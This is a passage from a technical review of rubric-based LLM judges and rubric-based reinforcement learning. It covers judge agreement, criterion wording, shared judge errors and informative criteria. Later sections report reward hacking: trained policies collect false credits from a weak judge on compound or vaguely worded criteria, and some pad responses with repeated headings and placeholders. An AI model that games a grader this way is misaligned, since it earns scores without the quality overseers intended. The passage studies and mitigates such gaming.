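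A judge can match the group's label more often than a single rater does, because the average of several raters is steadier than any one of them. This happened on several of the six data sets, so human agreement isn't a strict upper limit for a judge. A higher match rate doesn't show that the judge understood the criterion better than people did.

### Are must-have criteria easier to grade?

ResearcherBench's weights let us check whether reliability depends on a criterion's importance. The table gives the agreement between two judges, Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. The last two columns cover only Gemini DeepResearch, the system both judges ranked first.

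| Weight | Verdicts compared | Raw agreement | Kappa | Raw agreement, top system | Kappa, top system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice-to-have) | 990 | 74.2% | 0.48 | 73.0% | 0.42 |
| 2 (supporting) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.57 | 76.6% | 0.39 |
| 3 (core finding) | 381 | 80.8% | 0.53 | 77.2% | 0.31 |

Across all three systems, the judges agreed least on nice-to-have criteria. For the top system, however, kappa was lower for more important criteria, even though raw agreement was higher. Chance agreement, inferred from these two statistics, rose from about 54% on nice-to-have criteria to 67% on core findings, probably because a strong response meets most of the core criteria.

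The evidence that must-haves are easier to grade is therefore weak, and it concerns only agreement between two models. An unreliable verdict on a nice-to-have affects a weighted sum less because its weight is small. A gate increases the effect of unreliable must-have verdicts because it depends on them, and those verdicts had the lowest kappa with the top system.

### Does a concrete criterion help?

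Cochran's study shows a striking contrast between concrete and holistic criteria. It compared two systems that answered questions about 24 research papers. One retrieved relevant passages, and the other browsed a wiki that a model had compiled from the papers. Each system answered 13 questions, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 26 answers from 1 to 10 on four criteria.

| Criterion | Rank correlation between judges | Gemini's average score minus GPT's |
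|---|---|---|
| Connects findings from two or more papers | 0.81 | +0.19 |
| Has a unified structure | 0.65 | +1.12 |
| Names contradictory findings | 0.41 | +1.50 |
| Is grounded in the sources | 0.04 | +2.27 |

The judges agreed most on the only criterion defined by something they could count. On groundedness, the most holistic criterion, they disagreed even about which system was better. GPT-5.4 gave the retrieval system an average of 7.00 and the wiki 6.31, while Gemini gave the retrieval system 8.15 and the wiki 9.69.

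Cochran preregistered the comparison's hypotheses and tests, but these correlations were an exploratory addition. Cochran also cautions that the study can't isolate concreteness as the cause, since it has only four criteria and they differ in other ways, including how far apart the two systems' scores were. On connecting papers, both judges gave the retrieval system just over 5 and the wiki between 9 and 10, and a gap that wide makes it easier to agree on an order. When Cochran compared the judges only on the difference between the two systems' scores on each question, agreement on this criterion was still the highest, at 0.71, versus about 0.3 for the others.

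On ResearcherBench, Rao and Callison-Burch grouped criteria by keywords. The judges disagreed on 21.5% of verdicts overall, compared with 27.9% for criteria that required critical analysis, such as an assessment of a method's limitations, and 14.8% for criteria that required a list. The highest rate, 36.7%, was for criteria with a quantitative requirement, but it is based on only 30 verdicts and may be due to chance. A number can also leave room for interpretation, as "about 150 mEq" does in the bicarbonate rubric.

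Overlapping criteria can cause worse problems than vague ones. Two of the RiceChem questions have one criterion for a full explanation and another for a partial explanation of the same point. On the "partial" criterion, the judge matched the human grade on only 16% of 32 answers in one question (kappa −0.39, worse than chance) and 45% in the other (kappa 0.11). According to Rao and Callison-Burch, the judge tended to give credit for partial explanations where the human grader had not. A likely reason is that a full explanation also contains a partial one, so the judge marked both criteria as met, while the teaching assistants treated them as alternatives. Rewording the "partial" criterion as "gives a partial but not a full explanation" would remove the ambiguity, and so would using a single criterion with three levels.

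A confusing rule for recording the verdict can also reverse it. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim tested it on a reply that was only a question to the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed the first step, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the reply. Negative criteria can cause the same reversals. An explanation before the verdict would not have been enough to prevent them here, since Haiku's reasoning was right.

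### Yes/no verdicts, graded verdicts and examples

Rao and Callison-Burch compared criterion formats on their set of 100 chatbot conversations. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, and 38% to 58% of the time on the four graded criteria. On those four, though, it was within one level of the label 85% to 93% of the time. Its kappa, calculated with the version suited to each format, was higher on naturalness, which has four levels (0.72), than on factual accuracy (0.64).

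These results can't establish which format is better. Only one criterion is yes/no, so the effect of the format can't be separated from the effect of the subject, and a language model wrote the reference labels. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend yes/no verdicts where a clear threshold exists and graded verdicts where differences in degree matter.

The remaining criterion was whether each response was too brief, too long or the right length. The judge recognised 70% of the responses labelled too brief, but only about 2 of the 14 labelled too long. Training with this judge would do little to discourage padding, even if the rubric had a criterion against it.

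Rubric writers often add examples to clarify criteria. Han and Kim cite ResearchRubrics as evidence that concrete examples in a criterion improve agreement with people, while having a model elaborate the criteria reduces it. They also cite Huynh and colleagues, who found that examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tend to help, while more complex rubrics hurt.

Showing a judge graded examples can improve its accuracy only slightly. On RiceChem, five graded answers raised the judge's agreement with the human grades from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but introducing 32 new errors. On the chatbot conversations, removing the examples lowered agreement by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The choice of judge mattered far more. With the same rubric and examples, the three models matched 60.4%,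 51.0% and 19.4% of the labels.

### What if the judge can't tell?

A yes/no format forces the judge to choose even when the response doesn't contain enough information. The Autorubric framework therefore allows a third verdict, "cannot assess". The developer decides in advance whether a criterion with this verdict drops out of the score, counts as zero, earns partial credit or counts as a failure.

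Whether to drop a criterion the judge can't grade or count it as zero can matter more than the choice between similar weights. Suppose the judge can't tell whether the bicarbonate answer, which scored 4.3 out of 5.3, uses the patient's data accurately. That criterion has a weight of 0.7. The score is 3.6 / 4.6, or 0.78, if the criterion is dropped, and 3.6 / 5.3, or 0.68, if it counts as zero.

Some judges also output a confidence score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two models that return only a probability for each permitted verdict. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, a randomly chosen correct verdict would have a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one half of the time. For Jev, this happened 57% to 70% of the time on six data sets with graded scales, and 49% of the time on a seventh. Jev's confidence therefore gives some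 warning of errors, but not enough to identify them reliably.

### Removing the criteria that judges dispute

A developer who doesn't trust some criteria can remove them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, estimate how consistently judges can apply each criterion, which they call its measurability. Several judges grade the same n responses, and nₐ is the number of responses on which all the judges agree. The score for criterion j is

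q̂ⱼ = (1 + nₐ) / (2 + n)

The added 1 and 2 work like two imaginary responses, one on which the judges agree and one on which they don't. They keep the score from being extreme when there are few responses. If the judges agree on 9 of 10 responses, the score is 10 / 12, or 0.83, and the criterion passes the strictest threshold tested, 0.80. If they agree on 8, the score is 0.75 and the criterion fails. A criterion with only two responses also scores 0.75 and fails, even if the judges agree on both.

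The method replaces a stricter rule that kept a criterion only if every judge agreed on every response. With three judges and ten responses, that rule kept 25.5% of the criteria, which is roughly what one would expect if each judge made random errors 4.5% of the time. If so, grading 20 responses would leave only about 6.5%, because each additional response is another chance for an error to eliminate a good criterion. The measurability score doesn't have this problem, since it depends on the rate of agreement.

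On JudgmentBench, a legal benchmark, applying the filter at the 0.80 threshold raised kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human verdict from 0.60 to 0.74. On two groups of financial research tasks, kappa rose from 0.85 to 0.97 and from 0.88 to 0.97, but the reference verdicts for those tasks came from a language model.

The filter also reduces what the rubrics cover. It removed more than half of the criteria in both financial groups, keeping 286 of 624 in one and 81 of 195 in the other. The paper gives no count for JudgmentBench. The higher kappa doesn't mean that the judges improved, because it leaves out the criteria they found hardest. In the walking tour example, "stays under 300 words" would easily pass the filter, but "the parents can manage the route" might not, although it matters much more.

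Measurability is also only loosely related to agreement with people. Its correlation with each criterion's kappa was 0.59 and 0.56 in the financial groups, but 0.13 on JudgmentBench, where the judges marked 56% to 63% of the criteria as met and people marked 47%. If all the judges are lenient in the same way, they agree with each other, so the filter can't detect their leniency.

The method also needs at least three judges. With two, complete agreement is the same as agreement between the pair, so the score contains no separate information about the criterion. Chen and colleagues had only two judges on two benchmarks, including HealthBench, and found no additional gain on either.

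### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

Han and Kim tried to repair disputed criteria instead of removing them. They split each benchmark's grading guide into smaller criteria and had their five judges apply them to a development sample. They then selected the criteria the judges disagreed on most, up to half of those for each quality. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote each selected criterion after reading the disputed items and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it also added examples of items that all the judges had passed or failed. The procedure used no human verdicts.

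As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of criteria that the procedure had not selected. The researchers set their hypotheses before the evaluation. The table shows the results on SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings.

| Version of the rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
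| Other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement between the judges by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092) but didn't detectably change agreement with experts. The control did slightly better on agreement with experts, although the interval for that difference just includes zero.

On HealthBench and USR, a set of dialogue replies, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the study's criteria for success. The HealthBench test was weak because the procedure changed only 5 of the 34 rubric criteria, and those 5 applied to 15% of the test items.

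Han and Kim suggest that this happens because a vague criterion has several possible readings, and without human verdicts the rewriting model has no way to identify the one the experts meant. If it picks another, the new wording leads all the judges to the same wrong reading. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, and human verdicts or the original instructions to decide how to fix them. Mehta and colleagues' procedure for ComplexConstraints uses human verdicts from the start, since writers check the judge's verdicts against their own.

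### The errors that judges share

A panel of judges helps most when its members make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* by comparing Jev with three ordinary language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table shows average quadratic-weighted kappas on seven data sets with graded scales. The last column compares each human rater with the average of the others and has no figure for HelpSteer2.

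| Data set | Judges with each other | Judges with human labels | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| FED (single chatbot replies) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED (whole dialogues) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| USR (Topical-Chat replies) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
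| USR (PersonaChat replies) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels on all seven. Noise in the labels could explain some of this gap, because it lowers the judges' agreement with people but not with each other. A shared tendency to give low scores could also contribute. On the essays, people put 36% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three language models each put at most about 4% there.

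Rao and Callison-Burch therefore took the 12 wrong verdicts on each data set about which Jev was most confident, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 96.0% gave the same wrong answer as Jev. The expected figure was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer for other items with the same criterion and human label, so the comparison accounts for a general tendency towards low scores. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9%.

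Some of these verdicts may not be errors. On the data sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges also read the researchers' versions of the rubrics, not the raters' original instructions, so they may have lacked information that the raters had. Even so, a second judge would be no more useful, because it would still agree with the first judge where the first judge's verdict differs from the human one.

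This limits how much a panel of judges can improve accuracy. When Jev passed its less certain verdicts to one of the three language models, accuracy was at most 2.7 points above that of the best single judge, even with the ideal confidence threshold for each data set. The main benefit of passing on verdicts was lower cost. The median verdict of the whole group was never clearly more accurate than its best member.

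Agreement with human labels can mislead too. On LFQA, the judges matched the labels 65% to 72% of the time, while a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched them 68% of the time. The labels evidently reflect something besides the qualities named in the criteria, so a judge could agree with them often by recognising ChatGPT's style.

### From reliability to validity

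Low reliability limits validity, because a judge that often contradicts itself can't measure any quality well, but high reliability doesn't guarantee validity. In Cochran's study, a model checked whether cited passages supported the claims in answers from a retrieval system and a wiki. A bug cut passages off after 1,500 characters, which affected nearly all of the retrieval system's citations and none of the wiki's. The model judged 18.9% of the retrieval system's cited claims to be supported, and a similar 22.7% when Cochran reran it with the same bug. With the full passages, it judged 53.8% to be supported.

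A comparison with two human annotators on 100 claims revealed this error, which repeating the grading would never have done. Checking a sample of that size takes little work compared with writing a rubric. The sample is most useful if it includes enough failures, since 5 failures in 100 verdicts are too few to show much about whether the judge can recognise one.

Even perfect agreement with people on every verdict would leave open whether the rubric has the right criteria.

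## Which criteria can a model satisfy on paper only?

A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in evaluation. In evaluation, one wrong verdict barely changes the result. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) calculates that reversing a single verdict shifts a model's mean score over 100 hard HealthBench tasks by only 0.00085 on average. In training, the verdicts determine which responses become more likely, so the policy moves towards whatever the judge wrongly credits.

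Suppose a judge accepts "start with a smaller dose" as a recommendation of about 150 mEq, and 4% of an untrained model's answers to the bicarbonate question contain this phrase instead of the dose. The criterion is worth 0.19 of the score, so the mistake raises the model's average by less than 0.01. In training, however, an answer with the phrase scores 0.19 more than the same answer without it, so the phrase becomes more common. If it ends up replacing the dose in every answer, the same unchanged judge is wrong about this criterion every time, and the average is 0.19 too high.

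*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The noise largely averages out over many updates, as do unrelated errors in rubrics. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias instead of the quality.

### Counting the credits that a stronger panel rejects

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from the judge's errors. The medical run described earlier was one of four, in which the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on medical or science prompts with either a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) or a weak one (GPT-4o-mini). They also compared both judges' verdicts with those of the panel that graded the earlier run (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The strong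 judge matched the panel's majority verdict on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak judge matched it on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. In 10% of all its verdicts in medicine and 20% in science, the weak judge credited a criterion that the panel's majority rejected, so most of its errors favoured the policy.

Every 25 training steps, the panel graded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts per subject, using the same rubrics as the training judge. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

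E = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

Here w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Otherwise, each is 0. If a policy gains credit on three criteria with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the whole panel rejects only the second, the rate is 0.7 / 2.0, or 35%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
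| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credits were false. Larger policies did no better. In medicine, the rate for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate can also rise without more exploitation, because some verdicts change by chance and these make up more of the new credits once a policy stops improving. But the medical policy trained with the weak judge also later got worse on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded it on physicians' criteria. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

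The panel makes mistakes too. Measured against experts' verdicts on other responses, its members had macro-F1 scores between 79.4% and 81.3%, and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80%. Some of the strong judge's "false" credits may therefore be the panel's errors. GPT-4o-mini scored only 4 to 6 points below GPT-OSS-120B, even though the two judges led to very different training runs.

Grading with the panel takes three calls to expensive models, so the researchers also tried a check that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sampled ten responses per prompt, and compared the probability that the policy assigns to these responses with and without the rubric. This difference, the self-internalization gap, narrows as the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through, within 100 steps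 of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop training.

### Which wordings let a response through

The researchers collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The table gives the share of each type, with invented examples based on the bicarbonate question.

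| What the judge did | Share | Criterion | Response that wrongly passes | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credited a compound criterion that was only partly met | 36.0% | Uses the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 values | Uses only the weight and pH | A separate criterion for each value, such as "Uses a pH of 7.05" |
| Treated unstated content as stated | 34.6% | Explains why treatment begins with a partial correction | "Begin with a partial correction" | Names at least one harm that correcting the acidosis too fast can cause |
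| Matched only the topic or a related concept | 29.4% | Recommends a suitable initial dose | Recommends the full 780 mEq | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours |

In nearly all the compound errors, the criterion required two different things and the judge checked only one. Lists that were too short accounted for 3% of all cases. The errors about unstated content were split almost evenly between claims the judge inferred from context and claims that lacked a required reason or qualifier.

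Telling the judge to be strict is not enough. The grading prompt in these runs told the judge to credit a criterion only if the response met every part, but it made an exception for criteria that contain "such as", "for example" or "including", where one of the listed examples is enough. The criterion "uses the patient's data, including weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3" therefore requires only one of the four. Grading each criterion in a separate call didn't solve the problem either, since it changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

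The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the three types made up nearly the same shares of those credits with both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Rewording should therefore help whichever judge a developer uses. However, the shares don't show which wording is riskiest, because they also depend on how common each kind of criterion is. If most criteria in the rubrics were compound, 36% would be a low share. The researchers also didn't train a policy on reworded criteria to see whether the false credits disappeared.

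Guides for writing rubrics recommend similar changes. Shen and colleagues' instructions tell writers to put the answer in the criterion, as GIM's guidelines do. For example, a criterion that asks for any winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics has to list all three, so that the judge doesn't have to remember them. Yang and colleagues, who built RubricArmor, add a useful test: a response should be able to fail any one criterion in a list and still pass the rest.

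A precise criterion can create a new loophole if it specifies an answer's words instead of its content. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces a model-written rubric for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One of its 16 criteria requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each, and a third requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". Even if a judge graded all three perfectly, a policy could satisfy them without giving any correct information about the injury. The criterion "States that the ligament is looser in young children" would be harder to satisfy with an empty phrase, though it leaves the judge more to interpret.

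### How far should an author split a criterion?

Splitting is the obvious remedy for compound criteria, but Mehta and colleagues recommend "maximum viable atomicity", which limits how far to split them. In training, partial credit for a confidently wrong answer inflates that answer's score and can also make such answers more common.

Suppose 15 of 16 responses to the bicarbonate question give no dose, and the other recommends 150 mEq within ten minutes. If the amount and the period are separate criteria, the dangerous response earns credit for the correct amount. If the responses are otherwise equal, it has the highest score in the group, and training makes it more likely. If a single criterion requires both, all 16 responses fail it, and the dangerous one gets no credit for the amount.

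Whether to split a criterion also depends on whether "and" or "or" joins its parts. Dixit and Hosseini (*Are We Grading Properly?*, 2026) tested this on HealthBench Professional, which marks bundled criteria with "all of the following" or "at least one of the following". They divided each bundle into equally weighted parts and had the same judge regrade the same responses. Splitting the "all of" bundles raised scores by 18.9 points on the affected conversations, because responses could now earn partial credit. Splitting the "at least one of" bundles lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, because a response that met one alternative no longer earned full credit. The effects reverse for criteria that deduct points.

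The ranking of six models stayed the same, so the choice may not matter much for a benchmark. Dixit and Hosseini recommend splitting bundles, but acknowledge that a rubric author may have meant "at least one of" literally. In training, splitting such a criterion would reward a policy for listing every alternative. If a walking tour needs a café or a bench for a rest, a plan with both is not twice as good as a plan with one. Rubric authors should therefore usually leave "or" criteria whole.

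The judge can check the parts of an "and" criterion separately even if the response earns credit only for meeting all of them. In *From Structure to Validity* (2026), a model splits a parent criterion into narrower ones, each a necessary part of the parent, joined by AND. A program could then credit the parent only if every part passes. The judge would answer one question about the amount and another about the period, but a response that gave 150 mEq in ten minutes would still earn no credit.

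Splitting the response into claims, instead of splitting the criterion, is a poor way to find what the response leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had judges break answers into separate claims and check them against a reference. On two datasets where the correct label depended on completeness, every judge tested was less accurate with this method than when it judged the answer as a whole.

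### Is a cheap judge good enough?

Plesner and colleagues describe training in their subtitle as "robust to erroneous rewards", which seems to contradict the findings on false credits. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and the largest also on the finance and legal tasks in PRBench. They selected 12 training judges from 52 candidates and had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the trained policies. The table shows results for six of the judges on hard HealthBench tasks. F1 measures each judge's agreement with the three reference models on "met" verdicts.

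| Training judge | F1 | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| None (untrained) | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Judges that agreed more often with the reference models didn't reliably produce better policies. Gemma 4 26B agreed less often than GPT-OSS-120B, but training with it led to higher scores. Averaged over all three subjects, it produced 95% of the improvement that the best judge in each comparison achieved. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks with it costs about $0.45, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. But Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, and they didn't train any policy with the expensive reference models.

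Training with some of the judges failed badly. Qwen3 8B had the same F1 as Gemma 4 26B, yet the policies trained with it performed worse than the untrained models, and Plesner and colleagues couldn't determine why. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the smallest policy's responses shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

The two studies mostly don't conflict, because an inexpensive judge can still be a strong one. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is one of the inexpensive judges in the other study. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, wasn't among the 12 judges in that study.

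The studies also measure different things. Plesner and colleagues compare final scores, while the exploitation rate tracks false credits during a run. A policy can collect many false credits and improve overall. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score still rose by 6.3 points, about three-fifths of the gain with the strong judge.

The length of training matters even more. Plesner and colleagues evaluated their policies after about 100 steps on HealthBench and 50 on PRBench, with 120 prompts per step. The runs with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B used about 130 prompts per step and continued for more than 450 steps. In those runs, the policy trained with the weak judge was about 1 point behind on HealthBench at step 100 and almost 4 points behind by step 450. A short run may end before the judge's errors do much harm.

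The type of error probably matters too. In an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers, random errors in up to 20% of the test results for coding tasks changed the outcome by only about 1 point. A judge that regularly gives credit when only half of a compound criterion is met makes a consistent error that the policy can learn to exploit. Agreement figures combine both types of error. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the judges' rate of false credits predicted its score better than their rate of false rejections did, but neither explained much of the variation.

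Plesner and colleagues say they didn't run a dedicated test for reward hacking, but they found with every judge that responses on PRBench grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. They can't tell whether the extra text was useful. Their results support using a cheap judge for a short run if a stronger judge checks the policy afterwards, but they don't show that training tolerates errors a policy can learn to exploit.

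### Hiding some of the criteria at each step

*Rubric Dropout* presents a method that is meant to make such errors harder to exploit, without improving the judge. At each training step, the method removes a random share of a prompt's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. It scores all 16 responses to the prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

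A phrase that satisfies one badly graded criterion then earns a reward only on some of the steps. If the method drops each criterion independently with probability f, the variance that this adds to a response's advantage (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation) is

f(1 − f) Σ w²δ²

where w is a criterion's weight and δ is how far the response's verdict lies above or below the group's average. Consider a response that leads its group by 1 on a single criterion with a weight of 1, and another that leads by 1 on each of ten criteria with weights of 0.1. Their average advantage is the same, but the variance is ten times as large for the first. Training should therefore learn less steadily from a trick that works on one criterion than from a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

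The formula also shows that hiding a must-have criterion disrupts training the most, because such a criterion has a large weight. The researchers suggest exempting such criteria from dropout, but they didn't test this.

They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the models on other tasks, from HealthBench for medicine and ResearchQA for science. In the ordinary medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%, while the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini marked 41.5% of the criteria as met when Sonnet did not, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%. The table shows Sonnet's average scores between steps 400 and 600.

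| Policy | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped more in science than in medicine. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter science policy eventually filled its responses to the length limit with repeated headings and placeholder lists. With 50% dropout, the share of criteria that only GPT-4o-mini credited fell from 37.3% to 29.5% in science and from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine. Dropping 60% of the criteria, which the researchers tried only in medicine, lowered the score to 27.7%, slightly below that of the ordinary run.

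The gains in medicine may be due to chance. The researchers ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50% dropout. The first run scored 26.2%, the figure in the table, but the second scored 23.1%, about the same as without dropout. The comparison with Block Dropout, the version that hides similar criteria together, also depends on which runs are used. Block Dropout's published advantage for this policy is 2.8 points, based on the later run of each version, but it was 1.1 points behind in the earlier runs. It did better in all five other comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, but each has only one run per version.

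Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The 8-billion-parameter science policy fell by 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and by 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5% near step 200, about 10 points above the best dropout run's later average. Stopping then would have helped more than dropout did, but GPT-4o-mini's scores were rising, so they couldn't be used to tell when to stop.

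## Which criteria give a model something to learn from?

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a criterion affects training only if some responses in the group meet it and others don't, however accurate the verdicts are. Suppose four responses to the bicarbonate question get these verdicts on three of the criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Met | Met | Met | Met |
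| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Explains the partial correction | 0.7 | Met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Score | 2.7 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Advantage | | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The advantages depend entirely on the explanation. Deleting the other two criteria wouldn't change them, and neither would raising the weight of the dose from 1 to 10. The higher weight would lower the scores to 0.15 and 0.09, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would shrink in the same proportion. The policy therefore learns nothing from this group about the dose, the one figure the user asked for.

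A criterion can therefore be important without being informative. Once the policy always meets a must-have criterion, the model stops learning from it. The criterion still offers some protection against regression, because if later responses begin to fail it, the verdicts differ again and the failures are penalized.

### How common are inactive criteria?

*RuACT* (2026) calls a criterion unreachable if every response in the group fails it, saturated if every response passes it, and inactive in either case. In the paper's training run of Qwen3-4B on RaR-Medicine, with eight responses per prompt, 25.2% of the checked criteria were unreachable and 35.7% were saturated. The inactive share stayed near 60% throughout training.

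In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and a set of questions about images, and found that about half of the criteria were inactive before training. The weights that people had assigned to the criteria had almost no correlation with how much the verdicts varied, and about half of the criteria with the highest weights were also inactive.

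Some criteria are inactive only by chance. If a policy meets a criterion 90% of the time, all the responses in a group will meet it 43% of the time with eight responses, but only 19% of the time with 16. Larger groups help less with criteria that the policy rarely meets. In the *RuACT* experiments, sampling 64 new responses produced a passing one for only 21% of the unreachable criteria.

### Difficulty and discrimination

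Item response theory, which statisticians developed for exam questions, describes when a criterion is informative. It assumes that each response has a quality z, and gives each criterion two parameters. The probability that the response meets the criterion is

P = F(a(z − b))

where F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The difficulty b is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The table gives invented parameters for three criteria, with the cumulative normal curve as F.

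| Criterion | b | a | z = −1 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | −1 | 1 | 50% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1 | 2 | under 1% | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Has a reassuring tone | 0 | 0.3 | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |

A weak policy, with responses near −1, cannot meet the dose criterion. For a strong policy, with responses near 2, nearly all responses meet both the formula and dose criteria. The tone verdicts vary at every level of policy strength, but they are only weakly related to which response is better. A criterion can therefore be a poor guide to quality even when its verdicts vary a lot.

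### Estimating quality from the verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues turn this model into a training reward, which they call Rubric Response Theory (RRT). A small network reads the prompt and each criterion and predicts the criterion's difficulty and discrimination. For each response, a program then finds the quality z that best explains the verdicts, and this z is the reward. It is the value that maximizes the product of P for every criterion met, 1 − P for every criterion missed, and a bell curve centred on zero that makes extreme qualities less likely. The network keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes.

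Suppose two responses both apply the formula, but one also gives the dose and the other has a reassuring tone. With equal weights, both score 2/3. If the bell curve has a variance of 1, the parameters in the table give them estimated qualities of 1.10 and 0.21, so they can now receive different rewards in training.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with several rewards, using GPT-5.5 as the judge. The table shows the share of available points that each resulting policy earned, averaged over four sets of medical, scientific and general prompts. DIVA and POW3R (Tyagi and colleagues) both keep a weighted sum but give more weight to criteria on which the responses differ.

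| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 70.0 |
| Weighted sum | 73.8 |
| DIVA | 73.1 |
| POW3R | 74.7 |
| RRT, network fixed during training | 75.2 |
| RRT, network updated during training | 75.5 |

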